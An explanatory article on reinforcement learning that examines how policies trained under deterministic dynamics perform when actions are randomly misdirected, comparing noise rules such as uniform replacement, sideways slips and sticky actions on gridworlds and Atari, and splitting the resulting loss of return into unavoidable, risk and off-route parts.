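# Do policies trained on clean dynamics hold up when their actions are randomly misdirected?

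## Policies, gridworlds and the test with misdirected actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent learns a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. Researchers often train a policy in a simulated world where every action has its intended effect, then measure how well it performs when some of its actions are misdirected.

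A standard teaching example is a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each step moves the agent one square up, down, left or right and subtracts one point from its score. If the agent steps into the cliff, it loses 100 points and goes back to the start. The shortest route takes thirteen steps: up once, right eleven times along the edge of the cliff, and down onto the goal. An agent that has learned this route scores −13 every time.

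Suppose that on each step, with probability 0.1, the environment replaces the agent's move with one picked evenly from all four. The replacement can match the original, so the agent still gets the move it chose 92.5% of the time. But all thirteen moves go as chosen in only about 36% of attempts, and each of the ten steps above the cliff carries a 2.5% chance of a fall. A fall on the fifth step, followed by a perfect second attempt, gives a score of −117.

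*Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a harsher version of the same situation. A point mass has to cross a 36 × 36 field in which about a third of the cells are holes, and with probability 0.3 a slip rotates the commanded acceleration by a quarter turn. A planner with a map of the field but no model of the slip computed the shortest path, and a controller steered along it. The point mass never reached the goal, because the shortest path runs close to the corners of holes. Poor training cannot explain this failure, because the planner learned nothing and computed its path as if every command would work.

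### The vocabulary of decision processes

The usual formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process. Its parts, for the cliff grid, are these:

- The state $s$ is the square the agent occupies. The agent has to act in 37 of the 48 squares, since ten are cliff and one is the goal.
- The action $a$ is one of the four moves.
- The transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Without slips, each of these probabilities is 0 or 1.
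- The reward $r$ is the number the agent receives after a step, here −1 or −100.
- The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The cliff grid uses $\gamma = 1$, so a point lost late counts as much as a point lost early.
- The return $G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$ is the discounted sum of rewards from time $t$ onward.
- The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing $a$ in $s$. A deterministic policy for the grid is simply a table with 37 entries.
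- The value $v_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ under policy $\pi$. The action value $q_\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return of taking $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The description also assumes that the agent can see the state, which Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats as a simplification of a more general case where observations reveal only part of the state. In the cliff grid, the agent sees where it has landed, even after a slip.

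The best achievable action values, written $q_*$, satisfy an equation that Richard Bellman's work on dynamic programming made standard:

$$q_*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} q_*(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

An agent that takes the action with the highest $q_*$ in every state acts optimally. Because $p$ appears in the equation, a change in the dynamics can change which action is best. A clean-optimal policy takes a best action for the slip-free grid in every square, including squares it would normally never enter. A noise-optimal policy has the highest expected return under one particular amount of slipping. The two policies may differ in whether they walk along the edge of a cliff.

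### Four ways to learn a policy

A learning agent does not know $p$. It has to estimate what its actions are worth from the transitions it experiences.

Q-learning keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$. After taking $a$ in $s$, receiving $r$ and arriving in $s'$, the agent moves the old estimate a small step, of size $\alpha$, towards a new target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

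To explore, the agent usually follows an $\varepsilon$-greedy rule: with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks an action at random, and otherwise it picks the action with the highest estimate. The maximum in the target estimates the value of best play from $s'$ onward, whatever the agent does next. The table converges to $q_*$ under suitable step sizes if the agent keeps updating every state-action pair. A pair that it never tries keeps its arbitrary starting value.

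SARSA differs from Q-learning in one term of its target, $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action is exploratory. *Learning to Play* (2026) distinguishes the two methods by this dependence on the next action. On the cliff grid with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Q-learning learns the route along the edge and sometimes falls off while exploring. SARSA's estimates include the penalties for those falls, so it learns a longer route through the upper rows and collects more reward during training. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks gradually to zero, both methods end up with the edge route.

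Tables are impractical for video games, where each state is a screen image. The deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network that estimates $Q(s,a)$ from the image. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the method, which learned to play Atari 2600 games from raw pixels. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's estimate and the Q-learning target. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains the two techniques that keep training stable. A replay buffer stores past transitions, and the algorithm trains on random samples from it, so consecutive updates do not all come from the same moment of play. A second copy of the network, refreshed only periodically, supplies the targets, so they do not shift with every update.

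Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, adjusts the policy directly. As *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) sets out, each iteration collects transitions with the current policy, estimates the advantage $A$ of each action taken (how much better it was than the policy's average in that state), and then changes the network's parameters to make advantageous actions more likely. Large changes are risky, because the data describe only the policy that produced them. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) therefore maximises the average of

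$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A\bigr)$$

where $\rho$ is the new probability of the action divided by its old probability and $c$ is a small threshold. With $c = 0.2$, raising the probability of a good action from 0.50 to 0.60 improves the objective, but raising it further brings no extra gain.

PPO and SARSA are on-policy methods, which improve the same policy that generates their data. Q-learning and DQN are off-policy methods, which can improve one policy with data from another. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) lists the ability to reuse old experience many times as an advantage of off-policy methods. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that PPO discards transitions from outdated policies. So once a PPO policy settles on a route, its training data come mostly from that route, while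 a DQN buffer still holds some transitions from earlier exploration, at least until newer ones replace them.

An $\varepsilon$-greedy agent on the clean grid moves in the same way as a greedy agent on a grid where the environment causes slips, replacing each move with probability $\varepsilon$ by one drawn evenly from all four. SARSA with a constant $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 therefore learns a route suited to slips at that rate without training on a grid that has them. Q-learning, with the same kind of exploration, learns the route suited to a grid without slips.

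### Training clean, testing noisy

Transition noise is randomness in the next state, given the current state and action. Action slippage is transition noise in which the environment sometimes executes a different action from the one the policy chose. The slip probability is the chance per step that slippage is triggered. An environment has clean dynamics without the added noise and noisy dynamics with it.

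The basic test is to train a policy under clean dynamics, freeze it so that it learns nothing further, and measure its average return under noisy dynamics, usually at several slip probabilities. If the policy kept learning during the test, its return would also depend on how quickly the algorithm adapts to slips. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, argue for scoring Atari agents while they learn, on the ground that a good agent should keep improving. That is reasonable for comparing learning algorithms, but the test here is meant to measure what the policy could already do.

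*MAVRL* (2026), a study of learning reward functions from several types of feedback, uses a similar test. It trains reward models and baselines without perturbation, keeps them fixed, and raises the probability of a random action from 0 to 0.8 in grid environments with cliffs and traps. Returns are scaled so that 100 matches an approximately optimal policy in the clean setting and 0 matches a policy that chooses uniformly at random. All methods fall to 0 at a probability of 0.8. Under the paper's noise rule, the replacement always differs from the chosen action, so at 0.8 the choice no longer influences which action the environment executes.

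Testing with noise is useful because the clean return on the cliff grid depends on very little of the policy. The nominal route, meaning the sequence of states the policy passes through under clean dynamics, runs along the cliff edge and includes 13 of the 37 squares where the agent has to act. The other 24, in the two upper rows, are off-route states, which the agent could reach but never does. The policy's actions there don't affect the clean return. Since each of these squares allows four moves, $4^{24}$, or about 280 trillion, deterministic policies follow the same route and score exactly −13. They include a policy that heads for the goal from every square and one that goes up from every off-route square, which after a single upward slip would push against the top wall until another slip freed it.

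Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) formalise this point in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They divide states into those a policy visits from its usual start, those it could reach but does not visit, and those that no policy can reach. They call the first two groups "on-policy" and "off-policy" states, terms unrelated to the two kinds of learning above. They call good performance in the visited states "repetition" and regard it as the weakest form of generalisation, though much published work tests nothing else. In a deterministic grid, slippage exposes a policy to off-policy states but not to unreachable ones, because every replacement is a move the agent could have chosen itself. Witty and colleagues had to edit the game to create unreachable states.

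An agent can even earn a high clean return without looking at the state, by executing a fixed sequence of actions (open-loop control). Under clean dynamics, the sequence "up, right eleven times, down" solves the cliff grid perfectly. But if one of the moves above the cliff slips to the left, the agent ends up two columns short, and the final "down" takes it over the edge. A closed-loop policy, which chooses each action from the current state, would keep going right.

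Atari games have the same weakness, since each game starts in the same state and the same actions always lead to the same outcome. Machado and colleagues tested the Brute, an algorithm that searches for good action sequences and replays the best one found so far. It averaged 6,909 points in Asterix against 3,501 for DQN, but lost to DQN in three of the five games tested. They then made the emulator repeat the previous action with probability 0.25 instead of executing the new one. The two actions could be the same. The Brute's average in Asterix fell to 308 points, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. Both algorithms learned under this noise, so the experiment doesn't show how policies trained without it would cope. It does show that a high score in a deterministic game is weak evidence that an agent can choose its actions in response to the current state.

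Slippage, which randomly misdirects an agent's actions, is easy to confuse with other disturbances. Observation noise corrupts what the agent sees without changing its true position. Reward noise corrupts the score the agent receives, which can mislead learning but cannot change the route a frozen policy takes. A change of goal alters what counts as success, but not what the actions do.

### Why so much of the evidence comes from small grids

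With 37 states and four actions, a computer can solve the equation for $q_*$ at any slip probability in a fraction of a second. The experimenter then knows the best possible return under noise and can check a learned policy square by square. In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) do this on a 3 × 4 grid where slips push the agent at right angles to its chosen direction. They compare learned policies with the optimal one across 620 combinations of slip probability and step cost. Unlike a frozen policy, their agents receive the true dynamics at test time, but the same check works for both.

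It also shows things that an average return would hide. One of their models had the largest average error in its estimated action values, 0.263, but chose the optimal action in 91.3% of states, the second-best result of four. This can happen because estimates that are far off can still rank the actions correctly.

None of this is possible in Atari, where nobody can list the states or solve for the best action in each. Witty and colleagues did not know the optimal values, so they had to compare agents by the reward they collected. But a tabular experiment on a small grid cannot show what a neural network carries over, helpfully or not, from states it has seen to states it hasn't. An agent with a table learns about each square separately, so its behaviour in a square it has never visited depends only on the starting values.

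## Kinds of action noise and what each one does

Researchers misdirect actions in several ways, and a slip probability of 0.2 means something different in each. We can compare them on one square of the cliff grid, directly above the cliff and about halfway along, where the agent's policy chooses to move right. A slip downward sends the agent into the cliff. A slip up or to the left adds two steps to its route if the policy then heads straight for the goal.

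Most of the rules share one form. Let $P(s' \mid s,a)$ be the clean dynamics, and let $K(b \mid s,a)$ be the probability that the environment executes action $b$ when the policy chooses $a$ in state $s$. The noisy dynamics are then

$$P_K(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b K(b \mid s,a)\,P(s' \mid s,b)$$

and each rule is a different choice of $K$. Here chance picks the replacement. Other work lets an adversary pick it, or adds Gaussian noise to the transition probabilities themselves.

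### Uniform replacement

With slip probability $e$, the environment discards the chosen action and draws a replacement evenly from all $|A|$ actions, including the one it has just discarded:

$$P_e(s' \mid s,a) = (1-e)\,P(s' \mid s,a) + \frac{e}{|A|}\sum_b P(s' \mid s,b)$$

On the example square with $e = 0.2$, the agent moves right with probability 0.85 and in each other direction with probability 0.05.

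The second term does not depend on $a$, which makes this rule easy to analyse. Averaging over the actions of a frozen policy $\pi$ gives

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P_e(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \Bigl[(1-e)\,\pi(b \mid s) + \frac{e}{|A|}\Bigr] P(s' \mid s,b)$$

because the policy's probabilities sum to one. The bracket is itself a policy: at every step it follows $\pi$ with probability $1-e$ and otherwise acts at random. Testing a frozen policy under uniform slippage is therefore the same as mixing it with a random policy and running the mixture under clean dynamics. The expected returns match too, provided that rewards depend on the action the environment executes. If the agent pays for the action it chose, for instance in fuel, they can differ.

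So an experimenter can run this test without changing the environment, and many published evaluations already include a little of this noise. In *Dopamine*, a software framework for Atari agents, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) list the settings used for C51, Rainbow and IQN, three successors of DQN. All three acted $\varepsilon$-greedily during evaluation, with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, so their scores were measured under uniform slippage, though with only about one slip in a thousand decisions.

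The same argument applies to any $K$ that depends only on the current state and the chosen action. Such slippage turns the frozen policy into another policy for the clean environment, so it cannot raise the return above the clean optimum. It can still help a flawed policy, such as one stuck against a wall, and Machado and colleagues note that $\varepsilon$-greedy policies tend to outscore greedy ones in Atari games.

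### Whether the replacement may equal the chosen action

The rule above is inclusive: the draw may return the action that the policy chose. *MAVRL* uses an exclusive rule, in which the replacement always differs:

$$K(a \mid s,a) = 1-e, \qquad K(b \mid s,a) = \frac{e}{|A|-1} \quad \text{for } b \neq a$$

On the example square, an exclusive slip probability of 0.2 gives 0.8 for right and about 0.067 for each other direction.

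Inclusive and exclusive noise rates are equivalent when they misdirect the same share of moves. An inclusive $e$ misdirects $e(|A|-1)/|A|$ of moves, so with four actions $e = 0.2$ misdirects 15% of them. An exclusive 0.2 misdirects 20%, which with four actions corresponds to an inclusive value of about 0.267. The gap narrows as the number of actions grows. An inclusive 0.2 misdirects 10% of moves with two actions and 18.9% with 18, the size of the full Atari action set.

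The conventions also differ in their chance level, the amount of noise at which the chosen action no longer influences what the environment executes. For inclusive replacement it is 1. For exclusive replacement it is the value at which the chosen action is exactly as likely as each alternative:

$$1-e = \frac{e}{|A|-1} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e = \frac{|A|-1}{|A|}$$

This is 0.75 with four actions and 0.8 with five. The grids in *MAVRL* have five actions, so its noise sweep stops at 0.8.

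Beyond chance level, the chosen action is less likely to happen than each alternative, so an agent does best by choosing the move it most wants to avoid. At an exclusive slip probability of 0.9, an agent above the cliff falls with probability 0.3 if it chooses "right" and 0.1 if it chooses "down". A policy that picks moves at random falls with probability 0.25, so a policy that has learned the correct route does worse here than a random one. A low return in this range is therefore little evidence of what the policy learned.

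With two actions, an exclusive slip always produces the opposite move. EnvPool's *toy text* documentation page, which covers a set of small standard environments, describes a chain of states with this kind of slip. At a slip probability of 0.5, the move is random whichever action the agent chooses. At a slip probability of 1, the agent would have perfect control again, with its two actions swapped.

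Papers don't always specify which convention they use. Machado and colleagues describe uniform noise as replacing the selected action with "another action", which leaves unclear whether the original can be drawn again. This hardly matters with 18 joystick actions, but in a four-direction grid, a setting of 0.2 misdirects 15% of moves if the original can be drawn and 20% if it can't.

### Slips to the side

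Many gridworlds only let the agent slip at right angles to its chosen direction. If $p$ is the probability of the intended move, then

$$K(a \mid s,a) = p, \qquad K(b \mid s,a) = \frac{1-p}{2} \quad \text{for each of the two perpendicular moves } b$$

and the agent never moves backwards. Nikulski and colleagues take their version from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, with $p = 0.8$ as the example, so each side has probability 0.1. A move that would leave the grid keeps the agent where it is.

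On the example square this gives 0.8 for right, 0.1 for up, 0.1 for down and 0 for left. The risk of a fall is twice what it is under inclusive replacement with $e = 0.2$, although the share of misdirected moves has only risen from 15% to 20%. This is because slips only go sideways, never backward, and an agent walking along a cliff always has the cliff on one side. If the agent chooses "up", it can't fall. The danger therefore depends on the direction the agent chooses as well as on the square, and the best route can change with the noise. In the grid of Nikulski and colleagues, an agent whose moves nearly always work takes the shortest path, even though it passes a square with a one-point penalty, but the agent takes a longer and safer path when slips are common.

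Frozen Lake, a widely used test environment, has the same rule with a much noisier default. The agent crosses a small grid of ice with holes in it and earns one point for reaching the goal. In the Farama Foundation's current Gymnasium documentation, *Frozen Lake*, the parameter `success_rate` sets the probability of moving in the intended direction, and the two perpendicular directions split the remainder equally. The default is 1/3, so "left" produces left, up and down equally often. With a success rate of 3/4, "up" produces up with probability 3/4 and left or right with probability 1/8 each. An earlier version of the page gives a fixed probability of 1/3. Because the probability can now be changed, describing the ice only as slippery no longer identifies the noise.

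At the default setting, the agent is equally likely to move in the chosen direction or to either side of it. The choice still matters, because the agent never moves in the opposite direction. In the standard 4 × 4 map, the square below the start has a hole on its right. An agent there that chooses "left" bumps into the wall, goes back up or moves down, but never falls in. EnvPool's slippery version of the cliff grid uses the same probabilities. A policy that always chooses "up" directly above the cliff cannot fall, though it drifts sideways a third of the time in each direction. A policy that is optimal under clean dynamics has no reason to make such choices. One that chooses "right" along the cliff edge falls on one step in three.

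*Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Parker and colleagues, 2026) parametrises the same rule by the total probability of a sideways slip, $1-p$. Its agents train on Frozen Lake without slips and keep learning after this probability is raised to 1/2, 2/3 (the Gymnasium default) or 3/4. At 3/4, the intended direction has probability 0.25 and each side 0.375, so an agent is more likely to move right by choosing "up" or "down" than by choosing "right". Either is then the better way to go right, provided the other possible moves are acceptable. A frozen policy that was optimal without slips would still choose "right".

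### Random neighbouring cells and slippery regions

Some experimenters randomise the agent's destination directly. In a second environment, a 10 × 5 grid, Bui and colleagues move the agent in its chosen direction with probability $1-e$ and to a random neighbouring cell with probability $e$. They set $e$ to 0.01 for the first half of training and 0.2 for the second. Writing $N(s)$ for the set of neighbours of $s$, and letting the draw include the intended cell (their description leaves this open), the rule is

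$$P_N(s' \mid s,a) = (1-e)\,P(s' \mid s,a) + \frac{e}{|N(s)|}\,\mathbf{1}[s' \in N(s)]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the middle of a grid every move leads to a different neighbour, so the result equals inclusive uniform replacement: 0.85 for right on the example square and 0.05 for each other direction.

The two rules give different results next to walls. Suppose the agent is in the top left corner and chooses "right", with $e = 0.2$. Under uniform replacement, "up" and "left" both leave it in place, so it moves right with probability 0.85, moves down with probability 0.05 and stays put with probability 0.1. Under the random neighbour rule, only two cells are available, so it moves right with probability 0.9 and down with probability 0.1, twice the chance of moving down under uniform replacement. In a narrow maze, where most cells touch a wall,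 the two rules could produce quite different tests at the same $e$.

The slip probability can also be a function of the agent's state, $e(s)$, that is positive in slippery regions and zero elsewhere. On the example square, the agent moves right with certainty if the square is not slippery, and otherwise its move follows one of the distributions above. *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulated 3D building with four rooms in a two-by-two arrangement. In the top right and bottom left rooms, the environment replaces the chosen action with a random alternative, at slip probabilities of 0.15, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6. The agents trained under this noise, so the experiment does not test frozen policies, but the design would suit such a test.

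When only some rooms are slippery, how much noise a policy meets depends on its route. At a slip probability of 0.6, an agent that spends half of its steps in the slippery rooms slips on 30% of its moves, while one that stays in a dry room never slips. The average return therefore reflects both how well the policy copes with slips and how often it is exposed to them. The slippery rooms lie on a diagonal, so an agent must cross one of them to get from one dry room to the other.

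Second, the four actions in the building are forward, backward, turn left and turn right. If a turn replaces a step, the agent stays where it is but faces the wrong way, and its next "forward" takes it in a different direction unless the policy reacts to the changed view. On the cliff grid, a slip changes only the agent's position, so "right" still moves it in the same direction afterwards.

### Sticky actions

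Sticky actions are the repeated actions with which Machado and colleagues tested the Brute. If the stickiness $\varsigma$ is the probability of a repeat and the policy chooses $a$ at time $t$, the executed action is

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

On the example square, the result depends on how the agent got there. If it arrived by moving right, its previous and new actions are the same, so it always moves right. If it moved down from the row above, it repeats "down" with probability $\varsigma$ and falls.

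The position alone therefore no longer determines the odds of the next state. Adding the last executed action to the state makes the process Markov again, but turns the 37 squares of the cliff grid into as many as 148 states. Finding the noise-optimal policy requires solving this larger problem. A frozen policy that takes only its position as input has to choose the same action in both cases, though only one is safe. An Atari agent usually receives several recent frames at once, and the motion in them gives it some information about which action the environment executed.

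The delay caused by stickiness follows a simple distribution. Suppose the environment has just executed "left", and the policy now chooses "right" and keeps choosing it. Each step independently repeats "left" with probability $\varsigma$, until "right" gets through for the first time. After that the two actions agree and the delay is over. For exactly $k$ repeats, the environment has to stick $k$ times and then not stick once:

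$$\Pr(k \text{ repeats}) = \varsigma^k(1-\varsigma), \qquad \mathbb{E}[k] = \frac{\varsigma}{1-\varsigma}$$

With the usual $\varsigma = 0.25$, the new action takes effect immediately 75% of the time, after one repeat 18.75% of the time and after two repeats 4.7% of the time. The average delay is a third of a step. Machado and colleagues print the formula with $\varsigma$ and $1-\varsigma$ swapped, as $(1-\varsigma)^k\varsigma$. That would make the average delay three steps and contradict their statement that a stickiness of 0.25 means a 25% chance of not getting the desired action right away.

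The derivation also assumes that the environment repeats the last *executed* action. If it repeated the last *chosen* action, a policy that chose "right" twice in a row would always execute it on the second step, and no delay could exceed one step.

A stickiness setting that is mild in Atari can be severe elsewhere. Atari agents usually choose an action once every four frames, and the environment repeats it in between. Stickiness applies to each frame separately, so with $\varsigma = 0.25$, a new action misses all four frames with probability $0.25^4$, or about 0.4%, and loses a third of one frame on average. On a grid where each decision is one move, the policy loses a whole move in 25% of the cases where it changes direction.

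This table gives the probability of each outcome on the example square when the policy chooses "right". All rules use a setting of 0.2 except Frozen Lake's default.

| Rule | Right | Up | Down (cliff) | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, inclusive | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Uniform, exclusive | 0.80 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Sideways, $p = 0.8$ | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Frozen Lake default | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
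| Random neighbour, inclusive | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sticky, last move right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sticky, last move down | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

### Why Atari researchers chose sticky actions

Machado and colleagues set three criteria for their noise. It should stay as close as possible to the Markov property, so the executed action may depend only on the agent's choice and the previously executed action. It should not make the games harder for algorithms that don't exploit determinism. And it should be easy to add without changing the emulator that runs the games.

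Some alternatives to sticky actions randomise only the start of the game. Each episode begins either with a random number of "do nothing" actions or from a position sampled from a human's play. The agent then keeps full control of its actions, though human starts can put it in very different situations. Everything after the start remains deterministic, so an algorithm like the Brute, which replays memorised action sequences, still does well. Idle actions at the start have no effect in the game Freeway. Human starts make scores hard to compare because a full game of Pong is worth up to 21 points, and an agent that joins late can no longer earn them all.

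Random frame skips, which OpenAI's Gym library implemented, are most similar to sticky actions. Each action lasts for a random number of frames. This changes only the timing of actions, but the agent can't react to events until its current action ends. The discount factor per decision also becomes random. Since every new action takes effect immediately, the agent has perfect reaction time.

Random delays, in which the old action continues for a random period, look similar to sticky actions but give the agent less control. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life by jumping off. With sticky actions, an agent approaching the edge can switch to "do nothing" before it lands, and the old hop will probably not continue long enough to carry it over. A random delay removes this option because the old action runs until the delay is over, whatever the agent chooses.

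Uniform replacement has the advantage of matching $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration. Machado and colleagues object that it can badly disrupt a policy in narrow places, and again cite the edge of the pyramid in Q\*bert, where one wrong hop loses a life.

Atari results still come from different settings despite their recommendation. Castro and colleagues turn sticky actions on by default, but the published settings for DQN, C51, Rainbow and IQN leave them off, so scores from the two sources are not comparable.

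### What a test loses by sparing narrow ledges

The objection to uniform noise is sound for a benchmark of learning algorithms. If a random hop kills the agent however well it has learned, the score partly measures luck, and the game has become harder for everyone. A test of a frozen policy should instead show whether the policy takes needless risks and what it does after being displaced, and both matter most in narrow places.

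On the cliff grid, sticky actions hide the first of these almost completely. Suppose a policy goes up from the start, right along the edge and down at the end. From any square in the upper rows, it also goes right until it reaches the last column. Under sticky actions with any stickiness below 1, this policy never falls, because it never chooses "down" above the cliff and so has no "down" to repeat there. It loses only a few points, by overshooting the first corner or bumping into the wall at the last one. Under inclusive uniform replacement with $e = 0.2$, it has a 40% chance of falling over ten choices of "right" above the cliff. A policy that walks two rows above the cliff needs two more steps than the edge route under clean dynamics. It would still score lower than the edge policy under sticky actions, but much higher under uniform replacement.

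Stickiness does expose some differences between policies. A variant of the policy just described goes right in the upper rows only from the first column, and goes down from every other square there, back to the edge. Both versions are clean-optimal, since each takes a shortest path from every square. But the variant arrives at the edge moving down, and with $\varsigma = 0.25$ it repeats that move a quarter of the time and goes into the cliff. It only reaches the edge this way after overshooting the first corner, so the problem appears on some attempts but not others.

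Uniform replacement reaches more off-route states, because it can push the agent in any direction at any step. However, a low score could mean either that the policy chose badly or that the only way to the goal runs along a ledge where no policy could do well. On a small grid, the experimenter can tell which by computing the noise-optimal return. Nobody can compute it for Q\*bert, so the objection of Machado and colleagues is strongest there.

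## Why a fixed policy loses return under noise: three separate causes

A fixed policy can lose return under noise for three reasons. Misdirected actions can make the task harder for every policy. The policy may have learned a route that is best only when every move works. And it may choose badly in states that it never visits under clean dynamics. A noise test measures the combined effect, but we can write the loss as a sum with one term for each cause.

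Let $J_e(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ from the start state at slip probability $e$. The sum involves the tested policy $T$, a clean-optimal policy $C$, and the noise-optimal policy $N$ for the chosen $e$. Assume that $T$ is optimal from the start state under clean dynamics, so that $J_0(T) = J_0(C)$. Then

$$J_0(T)-J_e(T)=\underbrace{J_0(C)-J_e(N)}_{\text{unavoidable loss}}+\underbrace{J_e(N)-J_e(C)}_{\text{risk loss}}+\underbrace{J_e(C)-J_e(T)}_{\text{off-route loss}}$$

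This is a telescoping sum, in which $J_e(N)$ and $J_e(C)$ cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. *POLAR* (2025), which presents an algorithm for learning treatment rules from patient data, uses a similar sum to separate errors in its estimated model from errors in its policy optimisation.

The unavoidable loss is the return that even the noise-optimal policy $N$ loses. It can't be negative if rewards depend on the executed action, because slippage then cannot raise any policy's return above the clean optimum. The risk loss is the further return lost by acting as if moves never slipped. It can't be negative either, since no policy beats $N$ under the noise. The off-route loss compares the tested policy with $C$, which takes a best clean action in every state. This loss can be negative because $C$ is not the best policy under noise, and an action that would be a mistake on the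 clean grid may be safer.

Most gridworlds have several clean-optimal policies. From the top left corner of the cliff grid, an agent can go right first or down first and reach the goal in the same number of moves. These policies earn the same return without slips but can earn different returns with them, so an experimenter has to state which one serves as $C$. Below, $C$ copies the tested policy wherever the tested action is a best clean action. Elsewhere, $C$ takes the best clean action that gives the highest return under the noise. Both policies then follow the same nominal route, and the off-route loss comes only from off-route states where the tested action is not a best clean action.

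In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) use a different rule to choose among policies that tie under the worst dynamics in a given set. They discard any policy if another does at least as well under all the dynamics in the set and better under some. An experimenter could choose $C$ this way, but a tested policy that picked the more dangerous of two equally short routes would then show an off-route loss without having made a clean mistake.

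### A ledge and a detour

Suppose an agent can reach a goal by two routes. One is a ledge of five cells with a wall on one side and a drop on the other. The other is a nine-step corridor with walls on both sides. The agent picks a route at the start and then always chooses "forward". With probability $e$, the environment replaces this move with a sideways one ($e/2$ for each side). A slip towards a wall leaves the agent where it is. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, each step gives a reward of −0.02, and a fall ends the episode without the goal reward.

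On a ledge cell, the agent moves forward with probability $1-e$, stays put with probability $e/2$ and falls with probability $e/2$. Staying put only delays the outcome. The probability that the agent eventually leaves the cell forwards rather than over the edge is therefore

$$r=\frac{1-e}{1-e/2}$$

and it crosses all five cells with probability $r^5$. It spends $1/(1-e/2)$ steps on average in each cell it reaches, and it reaches the $k$-th cell with probability $r^{k-1}$. Adding these up gives $(1-r^5)/(e/2)$ expected steps, so the ledge is worth

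$$r^5-\frac{0.02\,(1-r^5)}{e/2}$$

In the corridor, noise can only delay the agent. Each of the nine cells takes $1/(1-e)$ steps on average, so the detour's expected return is $1-0.18/(1-e)$.

A clean-optimal policy takes the ledge, and the noise-optimal policy takes whichever route is worth more at the given $e$. The table shows the results for a tested policy that takes the ledge and makes no clean mistakes anywhere, so its off-route loss is zero.

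| Slip probability | Ledge | Detour | Unavoidable loss | Risk loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.820 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.852 | 0.816 | 0.048 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.781 | 0.811 | 0.089 | 0.030 |
| 0.1 | 0.668 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.132 |
| 0.2 | 0.466 | 0.775 | 0.125 | 0.309 |
| 0.4 | 0.161 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.539 |

The ledge is the better of the two routes until $e$ reaches about 0.036, even though the agent sometimes falls. At $e = 0.02$, the agent falls in about 5% of attempts, and all of its loss is unavoidable. At $e = 0.2$, it falls in about 45% of attempts and loses 0.434 in total, of which 0.309 is risk loss.

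The detour is four steps longer than the ledge, which lowers return by 0.08 even without slips. The remaining 0.045 of the unavoidable loss at $e = 0.2$ comes from the time the agent spends bumping into walls. A noise-optimal policy can therefore lose return because it takes a longer route to stay safe.

The same two routes show how the off-route loss can become negative. Suppose they start at a junction that the agent never visits under clean dynamics but reaches through slips in one attempt out of five. A clean-optimal policy takes the ledge from there, but the tested policy takes the detour, a mistake that lowers return by 0.08 on the clean grid. At $e = 0.2$, taking the detour raises return by 0.309 each time the agent reaches the junction, so the off-route loss is about −0.06 per attempt. SARSA with constant exploration can learn such detours, as it does on the cliff grid.

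### Failing to return to the route

The off-route loss is easiest to see on a route where slips are harmless to a policy that knows what to do afterwards. Take a route of 20 steps, with a 10% chance at each step that noise pushes the agent off it. After a push, the policy recovers with probability $q$ and continues from where it left off. Otherwise it never reaches the goal. At each step the attempt fails with probability $0.1(1-q)$, so the probability of success is

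$$\bigl(1-0.1(1-q)\bigr)^{20}$$

This is 100% for $q = 1$, 82% for $q = 0.9$ and 36% for $q = 0.5$. All three policies succeed every time under clean dynamics because nothing pushes them off the route.

Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and steps carry no penalty. The unavoidable loss and the risk loss are then both zero, and the off-route loss is 0, 0.18 or 0.64. In this setting, a clean-optimal policy with $q = 1$ loses no return to noise.

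When the chance of failure per step is small, the formula is approximately $\exp(-m(1-q))$, where $m$ is the expected number of pushes along the route, here 2. Small gaps in what a policy has learned therefore reduce success more on longer routes. With $q = 0.9$, success falls from 82% over 20 steps to 37% over 100.

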